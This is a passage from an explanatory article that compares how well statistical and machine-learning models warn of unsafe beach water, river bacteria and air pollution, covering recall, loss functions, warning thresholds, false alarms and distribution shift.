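With that constraint, the model had a recall of 22% in cross-validation, where it predicted each year after training on the others.

### The summer of 2017

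The live trial ran from 26 May to 4 September 2017. Each day the laboratory posted its qPCR results, usually around noon, and the model's predictions followed about five minutes later. Morning swimmers therefore got no same-day warning, even with the rapid qPCR test.

Recall in the trial was 11.2%, half the figure from cross-validation, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the set-ups differed. The trial used five input beaches (Calumet, Rainbow, South Shore, 63rd Street and Montrose), four of which the final design excludes. The trial model was trained on two seasons of qPCR results, whereas the cross-validation drew on ten years of culture results and used each morning's cultures as inputs, which managers would not have had in time. The researchers also scored the trial against qPCR counts of enterococci, although the model predicted E. coli, because the city had paused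 its culture tests that summer. Any of these differences could have lowered the recall.

The fairest comparison is with the old model at the same 15 beaches. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the rates that Lucius and colleagues published.

| 15 Chicago beaches | Old model, 2015 | Old model, 2016 | New model, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3.2% | 3.7% | 11.2% |
| Specificity | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
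| Share of warnings that were right | 17.6% | 16.7% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy | 89.2% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy of never warning | 90.3% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Share of beach-days that were unsafe | 9.7% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| False omission rate | 9.5% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

Recall roughly tripled, partly because the new model warned more often. False alarms at these beaches rose from 1.6% and 1.2% of safe days to 2.0%. But the model issued warnings on only about 2.6% of beach-days, and random warnings at that rate would have caught about 2.6% of the unsafe ones. The model caught more than four times that share, so data from one beach does help predict contamination at others.

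Following the model's predictions reduced a swimmer's risk only slightly. In 2017, the chance of unsafe water was 6.2% across all days and 5.7% on days the model called safe. In 2015, it was 9.7% across all days and 9.5% on days the old model called safe. In all three summers, predicting safe water every day would have been more accurate than using the model.

The old model's recall at these 15 beaches averaged 3.4%, compared with 9.5% across all 20. Many of its few correct warnings therefore came from the other five, which include some of the most frequently contaminated beaches in the city. Citywide recall may not show that a model almost never warns of contamination at the cleaner beaches.

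Adding rain, sunlight, wind and lake levels to the new model did not help. Recall with these inputs was 6.0%, and only one warning in eight was right. Lucius and colleagues conclude that the rapid tests already capture the predictive information in the weather data, but they note that these data came from outside services instead of sensors in the water.

Some figures in the paper's text conflict with its results table. The discussion lists 90 correct advisories and 71 incorrect ones for the new model, which would make 56% of its warnings correct instead of 27%. The conclusion describes a 59% fall in the false-positive rate, but the 59% change was a rise in the share of warnings that were correct.

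### Beating the day-old sample

Without a model, managers usually have to rely on an old sample, so even a model with 11% recall should be compared with that practice. *Sunny with a chance of gastroenteritis* (Thoe, Gold and colleagues, 2015) made this comparison for five types of model at California beaches. Leslie Griffin of Heal the Bay, a Los Angeles environmental group, summarised what appears to be the same work at EPA's 2016 recreational waters conference, in the same session as Mednick's *Implementing Predictive Models*.

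The researchers built more than 700 models for 25 beaches, using two kinds of linear regression, logistic regression (which predicts the probability of exceeding the limit instead of the count), neural networks and classification trees. On average, the models caught 25% more poor-quality days than the day-old samples did. Classification trees did well, as did ordinary linear regression and logistic regression after the researchers tuned their decision thresholds. Griffin does not single out the neural network, the most complex of the five types, as a strong performer.

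The model's recall can't be calculated from the 25% gain because Griffin's summary doesn't give the number of bad days that day-old samples caught. If the samples caught 20 of 100 bad days, the model would catch 25 and miss 75. If they caught 60, the model would catch 75 and miss 25. The result therefore supports replacing day-old samples with a model, but not trusting the model when it classifies water as safe.

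According to the study's summary, beaches with good models usually had one dominant cause of contamination, linked to rain or stream flow. Models were less likely to do well where the water was getting worse over time or where contamination rarely exceeded the limit. Based on the study, managers at three beaches tried daily nowcasts in the summer of 2015, and the state then paid for a system covering up to 25 locations.

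Rain helps predict contaminated beach water, but only loosely. Lance Larson of the Natural Resources Defense Council matched ten years of samples from over 8,000 American beaches with nearby rain gauges. Nationally, 9% of samples failed, rising to 21% when more than half an inch of rain had fallen within ten miles in the past day. Telling swimmers to stay out after that much rain would therefore have been a false alarm nearly four times in five, and would have missed every failure in dry weather.

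### Few bad samples to learn from

Marlborough, at the top of New Zealand's South Island, has generally clean water, which makes contamination harder to model. Henkel and Thachapilly (2025), in *Predictive Models for Swimming Sites in Marlborough*, had up to 15 years of weekly summer samples for most sites. Comparatively few samples were above the national action levels of 550 E. coli per 100 ml in rivers or 280 enterococci per 100 ml on the coast, and many had bacteria levels too low for the laboratory to detect.

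With data this skewed, one or two very high readings can pull the whole regression line towards them. Henkel and Thachapilly, who work for the district council, therefore stopped predicting the count and classified each sample as "safe" or "unsafe". This reduces the influence of extreme values but leaves the classes imbalanced, so a model can still learn the safe class in great detail and the unsafe class hardly at all. The council tested three methods based on decision trees, including a random forest like Chicago's, against logistic regression, which gave the most robust results. The final models each use a single input, such as rainfall over the previous 12 hours.

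A logistic model estimates the probability that water is unsafe, and someone must decide how high that probability has to be before the website shows a warning. The common threshold is 0.5, so water with a 45% chance of being unsafe counts as safe. Henkel and Thachapilly suggest 0.2 to protect swimmers' health, and they accept that the site will sometimes show a warning when the water is safe.

They argue for using a model because the current information is poor. The public website LAWA shows the latest weekly sample, and many visitors assume it describes the water until the next sample. At Totara Flat on the Pelorus River, heavy rain in early December 2023 very probably made the water unsafe, but the sampler arrived near the end of the event, when bacteria levels were already falling. The only high sample of that summer came in March, and the warning appeared at least a day later and stayed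 up for a week.

Henkel and Thachapilly expect the models to catch every contamination event that rain run-off causes. Weekly sampling cannot confirm this because nobody measured the bacteria during most of the storms, so they are assuming the same link between rain and contamination that the models are built on.

### Two rivers in Iowa

Anderson and colleagues chose the Des Moines and Raccoon rivers as something close to a best case. The water utility in Des Moines tests both rivers every weekday, and its records from 2006 to 2023 contain more than 4,000 E. coli counts for each.

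The logistic models use one input, turbidity (the cloudiness of the water). Soil and organic matter make a river cloudy and often carry bacteria. A sensor can measure turbidity every 15 minutes. Streamflow was a much weaker predictor, and adding it to turbidity did not improve the predictions. The models issue a warning when the probability of exceeding the limit passes 0.5. On the Des Moines River, that happens at 48.4 turbidity units for the swimming limit of 235 E. coli per 100 ml. A second pair of models covers the limit of 2,880, above which agencies advise against most recreation on the water, including boating.

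The columns for never warning and for the false omission rate are calculated from the published figures.

| River and limit | Samples above limit | Accuracy | Accuracy of never warning | Recall | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Des Moines, 235 | 16.6% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 13.7% |
| Des Moines, 2,880 | 2.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| Raccoon, 235 | 35.3% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 16.4% |
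| Raccoon, 2,880 | 9.3% | 92.6% | 90.7% | 34.7% | 6.4% |

The most accurate model, for the higher limit on the Des Moines River, classified 97.9% of samples correctly but caught only about six of 88 dangerous ones, the smallest share of any model. The least accurate, for swimming in the Raccoon River, caught two-thirds of the dangerous samples there. Anderson and colleagues call accuracy "somewhat misleading" for data like these and recommend more study before anyone uses such models in real time.

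A "safe" prediction from the Raccoon swimming model lowers the chance that the water is unsafe from 35% to 16%, so about one "safe" prediction in six is still wrong. Where contamination is common, a model can have high recall and still be wrong in many of its "safe" predictions.

On both rivers, recall was lower for the higher limit, which marks more dangerous water. As with Delhi's severe days, some of these misses are less serious than they seem. If the second model places a sample of 3,000 below 2,880, the sample may still have triggered the swimming warning, so swimmers would be warned even if paddlers were not.

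The researchers tested the models on the same samples they had fitted them to, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is. With one input and 4,000 samples, this can inflate the results only slightly. The researchers doubt that a more sophisticated method would do much better, because safe and unsafe samples so often have the same turbidity and flow.

Local conditions explain some of the difference between the rivers. A large reservoir sits 9.7 km upstream of the Des Moines site, and soil and bacteria settle out in it. Much of the bacteria that reaches the city may instead come from local sources such as wastewater plants, which add too little water to noticeably change the river's level or cloudiness. The Raccoon flows more freely, so mud and bacteria arrive together when it rains.

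These rates cover only E. coli. Toxins from algal blooms have also been found in both rivers, and water that a model correctly classifies as having safe E. coli levels may contain them.

### What "85% accuracy" means on the Chattahoochee

A model announced in 2026 by a team led by Nasrin Alamdari at the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering appears to do much better. It predicts E. coli up to a day ahead from rain, river flow, turbidity and temperature. According to the college's *AI Tool Predicts E. coli Contamination in Real Time*, it "identified unsafe conditions with approximately 85% accuracy".

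That phrase could mean that the model flagged 85% of unsafe conditions, which would be an excellent recall, or that 85% of all its predictions were right. The college gives no recall and no count of missed days. Technology Networks' *AI Tool Can Predict E. coli Contamination in Waterways* also repeats the 85% without giving a recall.

The study area is on the Chattahoochee River in northern Georgia, according to GlobalSpec's *Pinpointing E. coli pollution in real time*. The US Geological Survey and its partners have tested the river for E. coli since 2000 in a national recreation area in metropolitan Atlanta. Aulenbach and McKee (2020), in *Monitoring and Real-time Modeling of Escherichia coli Bacteria for the Chattahoochee River*, report older data from the river, in which 15.5% of samples at the Norcross station and 30.3% at the Atlanta station exceeded the E. coli limit of 235. Calling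 the water safe every day would therefore have been 84.5% accurate at Norcross and about 70% accurate at Atlanta. A model with 85% overall accuracy would barely improve on that policy at Norcross but would beat it by about 15 percentage points at Atlanta.

Aulenbach and McKee also built models of their own, using linear regression on turbidity, season and the flow of upstream tributaries, among other inputs. They publish the full counts for Norcross:

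| Norcross, 518 samples | Measured above 235 | Measured at or below 235 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicts above 235** | 53 | 6 |
| **Model predicts at or below 235** | 12 | 447 |

The model identified 53 of 65 contaminated cases, a recall of 82%. Its false omission rate is 2.6%, almost four-fifths lower than the base rate of 12.5%. At the Atlanta station, the published percentages imply a recall of about 76%. These are by far the best results of any bacteria model discussed here, and the method is one of the simplest.

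The Norcross report gives the false negatives as 2.3%, which is correct but easy to misread because it is the 12 misses as a share of all 518 samples. The model missed 12 of the 65 unsafe samples, or 18%, which measures how often it classifies contaminated water as safe.

Several of the misses were probably narrow. The models went wrong mostly when the count was close to the limit of 235, where the measurement itself is uncertain. Earlier duplicate samples from the river differed by 3.6% to 35%, so two bottles of the same water can give results on opposite sides of the limit. The Norcross model benefits because the river's counts there are seldom close to the limit.

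The models also make no prediction for some hours, because they need every input at once and turbidity sensors often fail or give unusable readings. Over the study period, complete inputs were available 81% of the time at Norcross and 60.5% of the time at Atlanta. Recall does not count these gaps, but a swimmer who sees no warning may not know that the model was not running.

### The spills left out of the score

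Narrow misses are a smaller problem for the Norcross recall than the way Aulenbach and McKee tested the model. They scored it on the samples they had used to build it, after removing the outliers furthest from its predictions. Across the three stations, they removed 3.8% of samples, and 83% of those were unexpectedly high. They suggest that leaks and overflows from Atlanta's sewers may have caused these high readings.

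At the average rate, Norcross would have lost about 20 samples, 17 of them high. In the worst case, if all 17 were unsafe water that the model called safe, its recall would fall from 82% to 65%. The model may have predicted more than 235 for some of those samples, and these would count as correct warnings and raise the recall slightly. Aulenbach and McKee state that the models are not meant to predict rare events unrelated to turbidity and flow, and they advise extra warnings where such outliers recur.

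The Marlborough models have the same gap. Before fitting them, the council removed high readings that were unrelated to rain or river flow, including those from a broken wastewater pipe at Momorangi Bay. It built no model for the Taylor River, where sewage faults, wildfowl and dogs affect the water. Removing the high readings keeps them from distorting the estimated effect of rain, but it also means the model can't predict contamination from a broken pipe. If a pipe breaks on a dry day, the model will show the bay as safe.

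The Florida team also uses a sewage failure to promote its model. On 29 June 2023, tests on the Chattahoochee found E. coli far above the limit after a treatment plant at Big Creek malfunctioned and released poorly treated sewage. The team says its predictions can help with this kind of event by using data on upstream conditions. But rain, flow and temperature need not change when a treatment plant fails, and turbidity rises only if there is enough sewage to cloud the river. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering does not report whether the model would have flagged the water that day.

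## Why do models underpredict the worst days even in familiar conditions?

Models miss dangerous days of a familiar kind as well as unusual events such as the sewage release at Big Creek. A model trained on hundreds of similar days may still underpredict the worst of them, because ordinary training favors forecasts close to the average outcome.

### The average of a good day and a bad one

Developers commonly train a model to minimise its squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and measurement. Suppose smoke hangs west of a city and the wind may or may not turn. On past days with the same morning data, PM2.5 reached 120 µg/m³ one time in ten and stayed at 15 the other nine. The model has to give a single number, c, and its expected squared error is:

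0.1 × (120 − c)² + 0.9 × (15 − c)² = 992.25 + (c − 25.5)²

This is smallest at c = 25.5, the mean of the possible outcomes (0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 15). Since 25.5 is below the limit of 35, the model classifies the day as safe despite a one-in-ten chance of dangerous air. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would only bring the model's prediction closer to 25.5.

Correcting for bias would not help either. Over 100 such days, the forecasts and the measurements both average 25.5, so there is no bias to correct, yet the model misses all ten dangerous days. It predicts more than 35 only when the chance of measuring 120 is above 19%.

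Training a model on the logarithms of readings makes the underprediction worse. Developers often do this to keep a few very high readings from dominating the fit, but the model then predicts the geometric mean, which gives high values less influence than the ordinary mean does. Minimising the absolute error has an even stronger effect because the model then predicts the median.

| Training minimises | Model learns | Forecast at a 10% chance of 120 | Chance of 120 needed to pass 35 |
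|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 25.5 | 19% |
| Squared error of the logarithms | Geometric mean | 18.5 | 41% |
| Absolute error | Median | 15 | 50% |

Statisticians can convert the 18.5 back into a mean, but that only restores the forecast of 25.5.

Over a whole season, forecasts vary less than the pollution does. If a model predicts the expected pollution level and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the measurements, their standard deviation is only 70% of that of the measurements. If both are normally distributed, the measurements exceed a limit two standard deviations above average on 2.3% of days, but the forecasts exceed it on only 0.2%. The forecasts can therefore catch at most about 9% of the days over the limit, even if every warning is right. Real pollution data are more skewed, so the exact figures will differ. Forecasts made further ahead usually correlate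 less with the measurements, so they stay even closer to the average.

Kheder, Boy and Liu (2026), in *Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution at the kilometre scale*, call this problem oversmoothing and include Aurora among the models whose training causes it. Aurora detected 11% of high-pollution days in the 2023 test, but it also lacked data on fires, so it is unclear how much its training contributed to the misses.

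A single run of a chemical transport model simulates one course of events instead of an average, so its misses usually have other causes, such as wrong emissions. But averaging several runs, or replacing a forecast with the average of ten similar past days, shrinks the predicted extremes toward the mean again.

### Few dangerous days to learn from

Rare hazards also give a model few examples to learn from. If 40 of 1,000 recorded days were unsafe, perhaps four of those had a particular combination of wind and rain. Four cases are too few to show whether that combination is linked to unsafe days. Most training methods limit how much a few cases can change an estimate, which pulls the estimated risk back towards the base rate of 4%. The 960 safe days also make up most of the training score, so a small improvement on them can outweigh a large improvement on the 40 unsafe days.

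A decision threshold can make a model miss hazardous days even when its probabilities are accurate. If the hazard is rare and hard to predict, those probabilities may never reach the common threshold of 50%. The model would then classify every day as safe and have zero recall, even if it correctly identified days with a 20% risk when the average was 4%.

A common response is oversampling, in which developers copy the unsafe cases until they are as numerous as the safe ones. Here that means using each unsafe day 24 times. The model does warn more often, but its probabilities no longer match reality, because the copying multiplies the odds of an unsafe day by 24:

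- A true chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.
- After oversampling, the odds are 24 to 9, which the model reports as a 73% chance.

Someone who sees a reported probability of 73% will expect dangerous air on about seven in ten such days, but it will occur on about one in ten. Dividing the reported odds by 24 gives the true odds, which can be converted back to a probability.

For a model that estimates probabilities well, oversampling dangerous days and then warning at 50% has the same effect as warning at a true probability of 4%. The developer could have left the probabilities intact by lowering the threshold to 4% instead. Copies add no new information about what makes a day dangerous, and a flexible model may overfit to the quirks of the few copied days.

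### Predicting a high value instead of the average

Quantile loss changes what the model learns by penalising errors unequally. For a forecast of the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for each microgram of underprediction and 0.05 for each microgram of overprediction. In the smoke example, a forecast of 15 has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.95 × 105, or about 10.0. A forecast of 120 has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.05 × 105, or about 4.7, so the model learns to predict 120.

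A 95th-percentile forecast exceeds the limit when the chance of unsafe air is above 5%, and a 90th-percentile forecast does so when the chance is above 10%. The choice of percentile therefore sets how likely unsafe air must be before a warning goes out.

*FuXi-Air* (Geng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used quantile loss in a machine-learning model for Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The model forecasts six pollutants hour by hour for three days and gives 10th- and 90th-percentile values alongside its main forecast. The team trained it on data from 2016 to 2022 and tested it on data from 2023. In Shanghai, its root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) for PM2.5 was 15.6 µg/m³, which was 11% and 5% lower than the errors of two versions of the physics-based CMAQ model.

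Those gains are in average error, and RMSE is lowest when a model forecasts the mean. They are therefore little evidence of how well the model forecasts the 90th percentile, which measurements should exceed in one hour out of ten. Geng and colleagues report no separate score for extremes. They tested the effect of removing weather and emission data, but did not compare the model with a version trained on an ordinary loss, so how much the quantile loss contributed is unknown. They suggest that the model may be underestimating heavy pollution in Beijing, where PM2.5 errors were largest, although quantile loss is meant to address this problem.

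Forecasts of a high percentile frequently overpredict. Measurements should fall below a good 90th-percentile forecast nine times in ten, so an agency can base warnings on it but should not publish it as the expected level. Very high percentiles are also hard to learn because few past days reached them.

### Giving dangerous cases more weight

Another approach is to make errors on dangerous days count for more. *AirMPA* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in a machine-learning model that forecasts 13 pollutant measures worldwide up to five days ahead. In the last stage of training, half the loss comes from the error over all cases and half from the error on high-concentration cases. For PM2.5, the threshold for a high concentration is 25 µg/m³.

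Applying a half-and-half split to squared errors in the smoke example would raise the forecast from 25.5 to about 73. (AirMPA uses RMSE, so its numbers would differ.) The model would then correctly classify the dangerous day as unsafe. But it would also predict 73 on the other nine days, when the air was at 15, and its forecast would no longer be an estimate of the average.

AirMPA had a lower average error than the physics-based CAMS in about 90% of comparisons across pollutants and forecast lengths. In places where pollution was above the 90th percentile, its error was lower in 83% of cases, but it was only about as good as CAMS at detecting which places would be extreme. The error score for extremes covers only places where pollution really was high, so a model can improve it by predicting more pollution everywhere. Doing so would not necessarily improve the detection score, which also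 counts false alarms.

AirMPA beat Aurora on both measures, but Wang and colleagues did not test it without the last training stage, so the improvement may come from other parts of the design. AirMPA still underestimated some of the highest values in one ozone episode.

SynCast, a machine-learning model for the Middle East and North Africa, forecasts pollution in two stages and uses the second to capture extremes. In *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling*, Abeysinghe, Munir and colleagues (2025) train the first stage on logarithms with a loss that further limits the influence of large errors, and they acknowledge that this does nothing for extremes. The second stage refines the first forecast with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic pollution map step by step. Because the diffusion model learns to produce plausible maps instead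 of averages, it can restore sharp peaks.

Abeysinghe and colleagues tested SynCast with and without this second stage:

| SynCast, PM2.5, 24 hours ahead | First stage only | With diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (RMSE, µg/m³) | 5.656 | 5.587 |
| Detection of values above the 90th percentile (SEDI; 1 is perfect) | 0.6975 | 0.7158 |
| Error in the highest values (0 is perfect, negative is too low) | −0.0024 | −0.0019 |

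The average error fell by 1.2% and detection improved by 2.6%. The underestimate of the highest values shrank by about a fifth, though it was already close to zero on this scale. All three scores compare SynCast with CAMS data instead of monitor readings, so they don't measure how many dangerous days the second stage would have detected at a monitor.

To save computing time, the diffusion stage runs only where the first forecast exceeds the region's usual level by a set margin. It can raise a peak that the first forecast put too low, but it doesn't run if that forecast shows ordinary air where a dust storm is coming.

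### Forecasting several possible outcomes

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of each outcome instead of a single number. In the smoke example, it would give a 90% chance of 15 and a 10% chance of 120, and the user could decide what to do about the 10% chance of 120.

Foehn, the model Kheder and colleagues presented in October 2026, produces such forecasts for daily PM2.5 on a 1 km grid up to seven days ahead. It combines a physics-based calculation of where the air is coming from with a neural network that turns random noise into a plausible pollution map. Each new noise field gives another map, called a member, and the set of maps is called an ensemble. If three of 16 members exceed the limit at some place, the estimated probability of exceeding it there is 19%.

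Those probabilities are useful only if the members differ from one another by as much as the forecast tends to be wrong. At first, the spread of the members one day ahead was only 51% of the typical error, so the ensemble greatly understated the uncertainty. The team then trained it further on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalises an ensemble for being far from the measurement and for having the wrong spread. The ratio rose to 92% one day ahead on the same validation year, and the CRPS fell by 12%, but the error of the ensemble's average rose by 2%.

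Foehn had a lower average error than CAMS and Aurora across 6,324 monitoring stations in 2022. Its RMSE one day ahead was 12.7 µg/m³, compared with 15.2 for CAMS and 15.7 for Aurora, and its CRPS was 4.3, compared with 7.9 and 8.3. Part of the CRPS gap arises because CAMS and Aurora give single forecasts, so their CRPS is their average absolute error and can't be improved by expressing uncertainty. In India, Foehn was no more accurate than the other two, and its predictions were 10.9 µg/m³ too low on average. The 1 km pollution estimates it was trained on were already too low there.

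In a European test, Kheder and colleagues examined the training method more directly by retraining five other neural networks on the same inputs using squared error. The noise-based network was closer to the measurements and sharper at the peaks. The networks also differed in internal design, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

Foehn's results on extremes are mixed. The table gives detection scores (SEDI) at the stations for days above the local 99th percentile, with that percentile defined in two ways. "Today's reading" is the persistence baseline.

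| Threshold and forecast range | Foehn | CAMS | Aurora | Today's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 1 km estimates, 1 day ahead | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| From the 1 km estimates, 4 days ahead | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| From the station's own data, 1 day ahead | 0.44–0.45 | 0.44–0.45 | 0.44–0.45 | not given |
| From the station's own data, 2 days ahead or more | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.48 | not given |

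Foehn detects extremes better than CAMS and Aurora when the threshold comes from the estimates Foehn was trained on. When the threshold comes from a station's measurements, Foehn ties with them one day ahead and falls behind after that. Where a station exists, its latest reading detects extremes better than any of the three models, even four days ahead.

These scores use the average of Foehn's members, and averaging brings back the shrinkage that the ensemble avoids. Kheder and colleagues note that the average is smoother than the individual members and can miss a peak in forecasts made several days ahead. During a haze episode in January 2022, monitors in central Beijing measured 142 and 144 µg/m³ on two successive days. The ensemble forecasts issued one day ahead averaged 140 and 159, but those issued five days ahead put the peak too low.

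The probabilities can indicate a danger that the average does not. In July 2022, smoke from two large fires in south-western France reached a bird reserve. Five days ahead, Foehn gave the reserve about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 25 µg/m³, and according to the 1 km estimates, the reserve did exceed that level. However, the warning area was about five times larger than the area that turned out to be polluted.

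Nobody can use Foehn for public warnings yet, because the 1 km estimates it starts from become available only afterwards. All its results are for past dates.

### How likely must the danger be to justify a warning?

A probability still has to become a decision. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as a cancelled football practice, and M the cost of a miss, such as a child's asthma attack. If the chance of unsafe air is p, a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it does harm only when the air turns out safe. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. A warning is the cheaper choice when:

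p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified when the probability of a hazard is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The probability in the smoke example is 10%, so a warning is justified. Over 100 such days, warning every day would produce 90 false alarms, while never warning would produce ten misses, which are as bad as 200 false alarms.

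The same formula gives the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm implied by a threshold, even if its designers never discussed it. Warning at 50%, as in the Iowa river study, treats the two as equally bad. The 20% threshold suggested for swimming sites in Marlborough treats a miss as four times as bad. In the smoke example, comparing a mean forecast with the limit means warning at 19%, which treats a miss as only 4.25 times as bad. If the model is trained on logarithms, the ratio drops to about 1.5. Chicago fixed its false-alarm rate instead, so its calculation left out the harm of a miss.

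The rule works only if the predicted probabilities match reality. With the oversampled model described above, a 4.8% threshold would trigger warnings at a true risk of about 0.2%. The rule also requires enough ensemble members. Foehn normally produces four, so its smallest non-zero probability is 25%. On a day with a true 10% chance of danger, all four members of even a well-calibrated ensemble would stay below the limit about two times in three. With 16 members, that would happen about one time in five. Resolving a probability of 4.8% takes at least 21 members.

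Kheder and colleagues estimated the value of such warnings to someone whose protection costs 5% of the loss it prevents, which corresponds to a threshold of 5%. Foehn's warnings were worth more than twice as much as those from CAMS or Aurora. This is an upper estimate, because the team chose Foehn's best probability thresholds using the same 2022 data it used to calculate the value.

### Do people stop listening?

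A threshold of 4.8% produces many false alarms. On days that only just reach it, about 20 in 21 warnings are wrong. Critics of low thresholds argue that people who hear so many false alarms will ignore later warnings, including correct ones.

This objection justifies a higher threshold only if each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next warning. If half the public ignores every warning, whatever the false alarm record, a warning does half as much good and a false alarm half as much harm, so the best threshold stays the same. Any loss of trust caused by a false alarm counts as part of F, the harm from that false alarm. If it makes a false alarm five times as harmful, a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 20%.

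Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence that false alarms wear down trust. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different warning records. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. Casualty records can't show what people were thinking, but this is the pattern one would expect if they trusted warnings less.

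Hurricane evacuations provide contrary evidence. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders but came ashore in North Carolina. The false alarms had little influence on residents' decisions about whether to leave. People can easily understand a forecast that was wrong because a hurricane changed course, but they may be less forgiving when a smoke forecast fails without explanation.

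In *Days of Haze*, Zivin and Neidell (2009) studied attendance at outdoor attractions in Los Angeles. Attendance fell when the authorities issued a smog alert, but this effect had largely disappeared by the second consecutive day of alerts. They attribute this to people finding it harder to keep putting off plans, rather than to disbelief. Frequent alerts can therefore lose their effect even when they are all correct, which is a problem during week-long smoke episodes.

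LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested how false alarms affect decisions in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that contained different shares of false alarms. Their decisions were worse when the share was very high or very low, and reducing it slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice. If the same holds for smoke, an agency could keep a low warning threshold and lose less trust by publishing "a 10% chance of unhealthy air" with its warning.

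## What goes wrong when conditions differ from the training data?

A published probability is useful only if it is accurate, and a model's probabilities are most reliable in conditions like those it was trained on. Under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in training, a model can produce false negatives even if it did well on every past season.

### Three ways conditions can change

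Let X stand for a model's inputs, such as rainfall and wave height, and Y for the outcome, such as safe or unsafe water. P(X) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(Y) describes how often the water is unsafe. The model has to learn P(Y given X), the chance of unsafe water for particular inputs.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
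| Input shift (covariate shift) | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A storm brings more rain than any in the training data |
| Frequency shift (label shift) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Unsafe days become more common but look the same as before |
| Relationship shift (concept shift) | P(Y given X) | Often P(X) | A sewer pipe breaks, so the same rain brings more bacteria |

Input shift does not by itself make a model wrong. If rain always carries bacteria in the same way, a model that captured the relationship will still be right in a record storm. But the training data contain no storm that large, so the developers could not fit the model to those conditions or test it under them.

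A frequency shift that makes unsafe days more common leaves recall and specificity unchanged but makes "safe" verdicts less reliable. When 4% of days are unsafe, 1.1% of the hypothetical Model B's "safe" verdicts are wrong. When 20% of days are unsafe, 6.25% are wrong. The model's predicted probabilities of an unsafe day also become too low. Going from 4% to 20% multiplies the odds of an unsafe day by six, so a day that the model gives a 10% chance of being unsafe now has a 40% chance.

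Relationship shift is the hardest to notice because the inputs can look normal. After a pipe breaks, for example, an ordinary 5 mm of rain may bring as many bacteria as 30 mm did before. Outdated emission data, like Delhi's, cause a similar problem in a physics-based model.

### Why a random forest has a ceiling

Some machine-learning methods cannot predict a value higher than any in their training data. Suppose a random forest is trained on four days, with satellite smoke readings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and PM2.5 levels of 10, 20, 40 and 80 µg/m³. Each tree sorts the days into groups by smoke reading and predicts each group's average PM2.5. The highest average a group can have is 80, when it contains only the worst day.

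A new day has a smoke reading of 5. Every tree puts it in the group with the highest smoke readings, so no tree can predict more than 80. The forest's average will be lower because each tree trains on four random draws from the four days, with repeats allowed. About 32% of trees never draw the worst day, and those trees predict at most 40. If every tree keeps splitting until each group holds a single day, the forest predicts about 66 on average, whether the new smoke reading is 5, 50 or 500.

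A straight line fitted to the same four days can predict values beyond those in the training data. For a reading of 5, it predicts 95, but the true value would be 160 if PM2.5 kept doubling with each step.

The ceiling causes a false negative only if it is below the limit. A prediction of 66 is above 35, so the forest would still classify the day as unsafe, but it could never predict "Hazardous" air, which starts at 225.5. A forest whose training data never exceeded 35 could not issue any warning.

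Developers can raise the highest value the forest can predict by training it to predict the change from the latest reading. If the monitor reads 100 and the largest rise in the training data was 40, the forecast can reach 140. The forest still cannot predict a rise larger than any in the training data.

### Foundation models and California smoke

Developers train foundation models for time series on data from many fields so that users can apply them to unfamiliar series without further training, which is called zero-shot use. In *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events*, Huang, Jiang and Liu tested four of these models on smoke from California wildfires.

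The data are hourly PM2.5 readings from 79 monitors between 2013 and 2025. The researchers paired each of 1,375 fires with its nearest monitor and kept the 891 records that were long enough. Each model received 48 hours of readings, without weather or fire data, and forecast the next 6, 12 and 24 hours. The team also trained three neural networks from scratch on the smoke data. The best was a BiLSTM, a small network that processes the readings forwards and backwards in time. The team withheld whole fires from training to test on new fires.

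The team also made fine-tuned versions of two of the foundation models by training a small number of added weights on the smoke data. The F1 score in the table combines recall with the share of warnings that are correct. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and a perfect forecast scores 1.

| Model | Mean absolute error (µg/m³) | RMSE (µg/m³) | F1 above 35.5 | F1 above 225.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, trained on smoke | 5.16 | 12.58 | 0.648 | 0.626 |
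| Persistence baseline | 6.44 | 16.23 | 0.580 | 0.489 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | 5.56 | 14.37 | 0.607 | 0.478 |
| Moirai-2, zero-shot | 5.60 | 14.42 | 0.619 | 0.525 |
| Time-MoE, zero-shot | 5.92 | 14.95 | 0.618 | 0.468 |
| Time-MoE, fine-tuned | 5.49 | 14.07 | 0.619 | 0.486 |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 5.61 | 23.45 | 0.640 | 0.537 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 5.43 | 15.67 | 0.623 | 0.511 |

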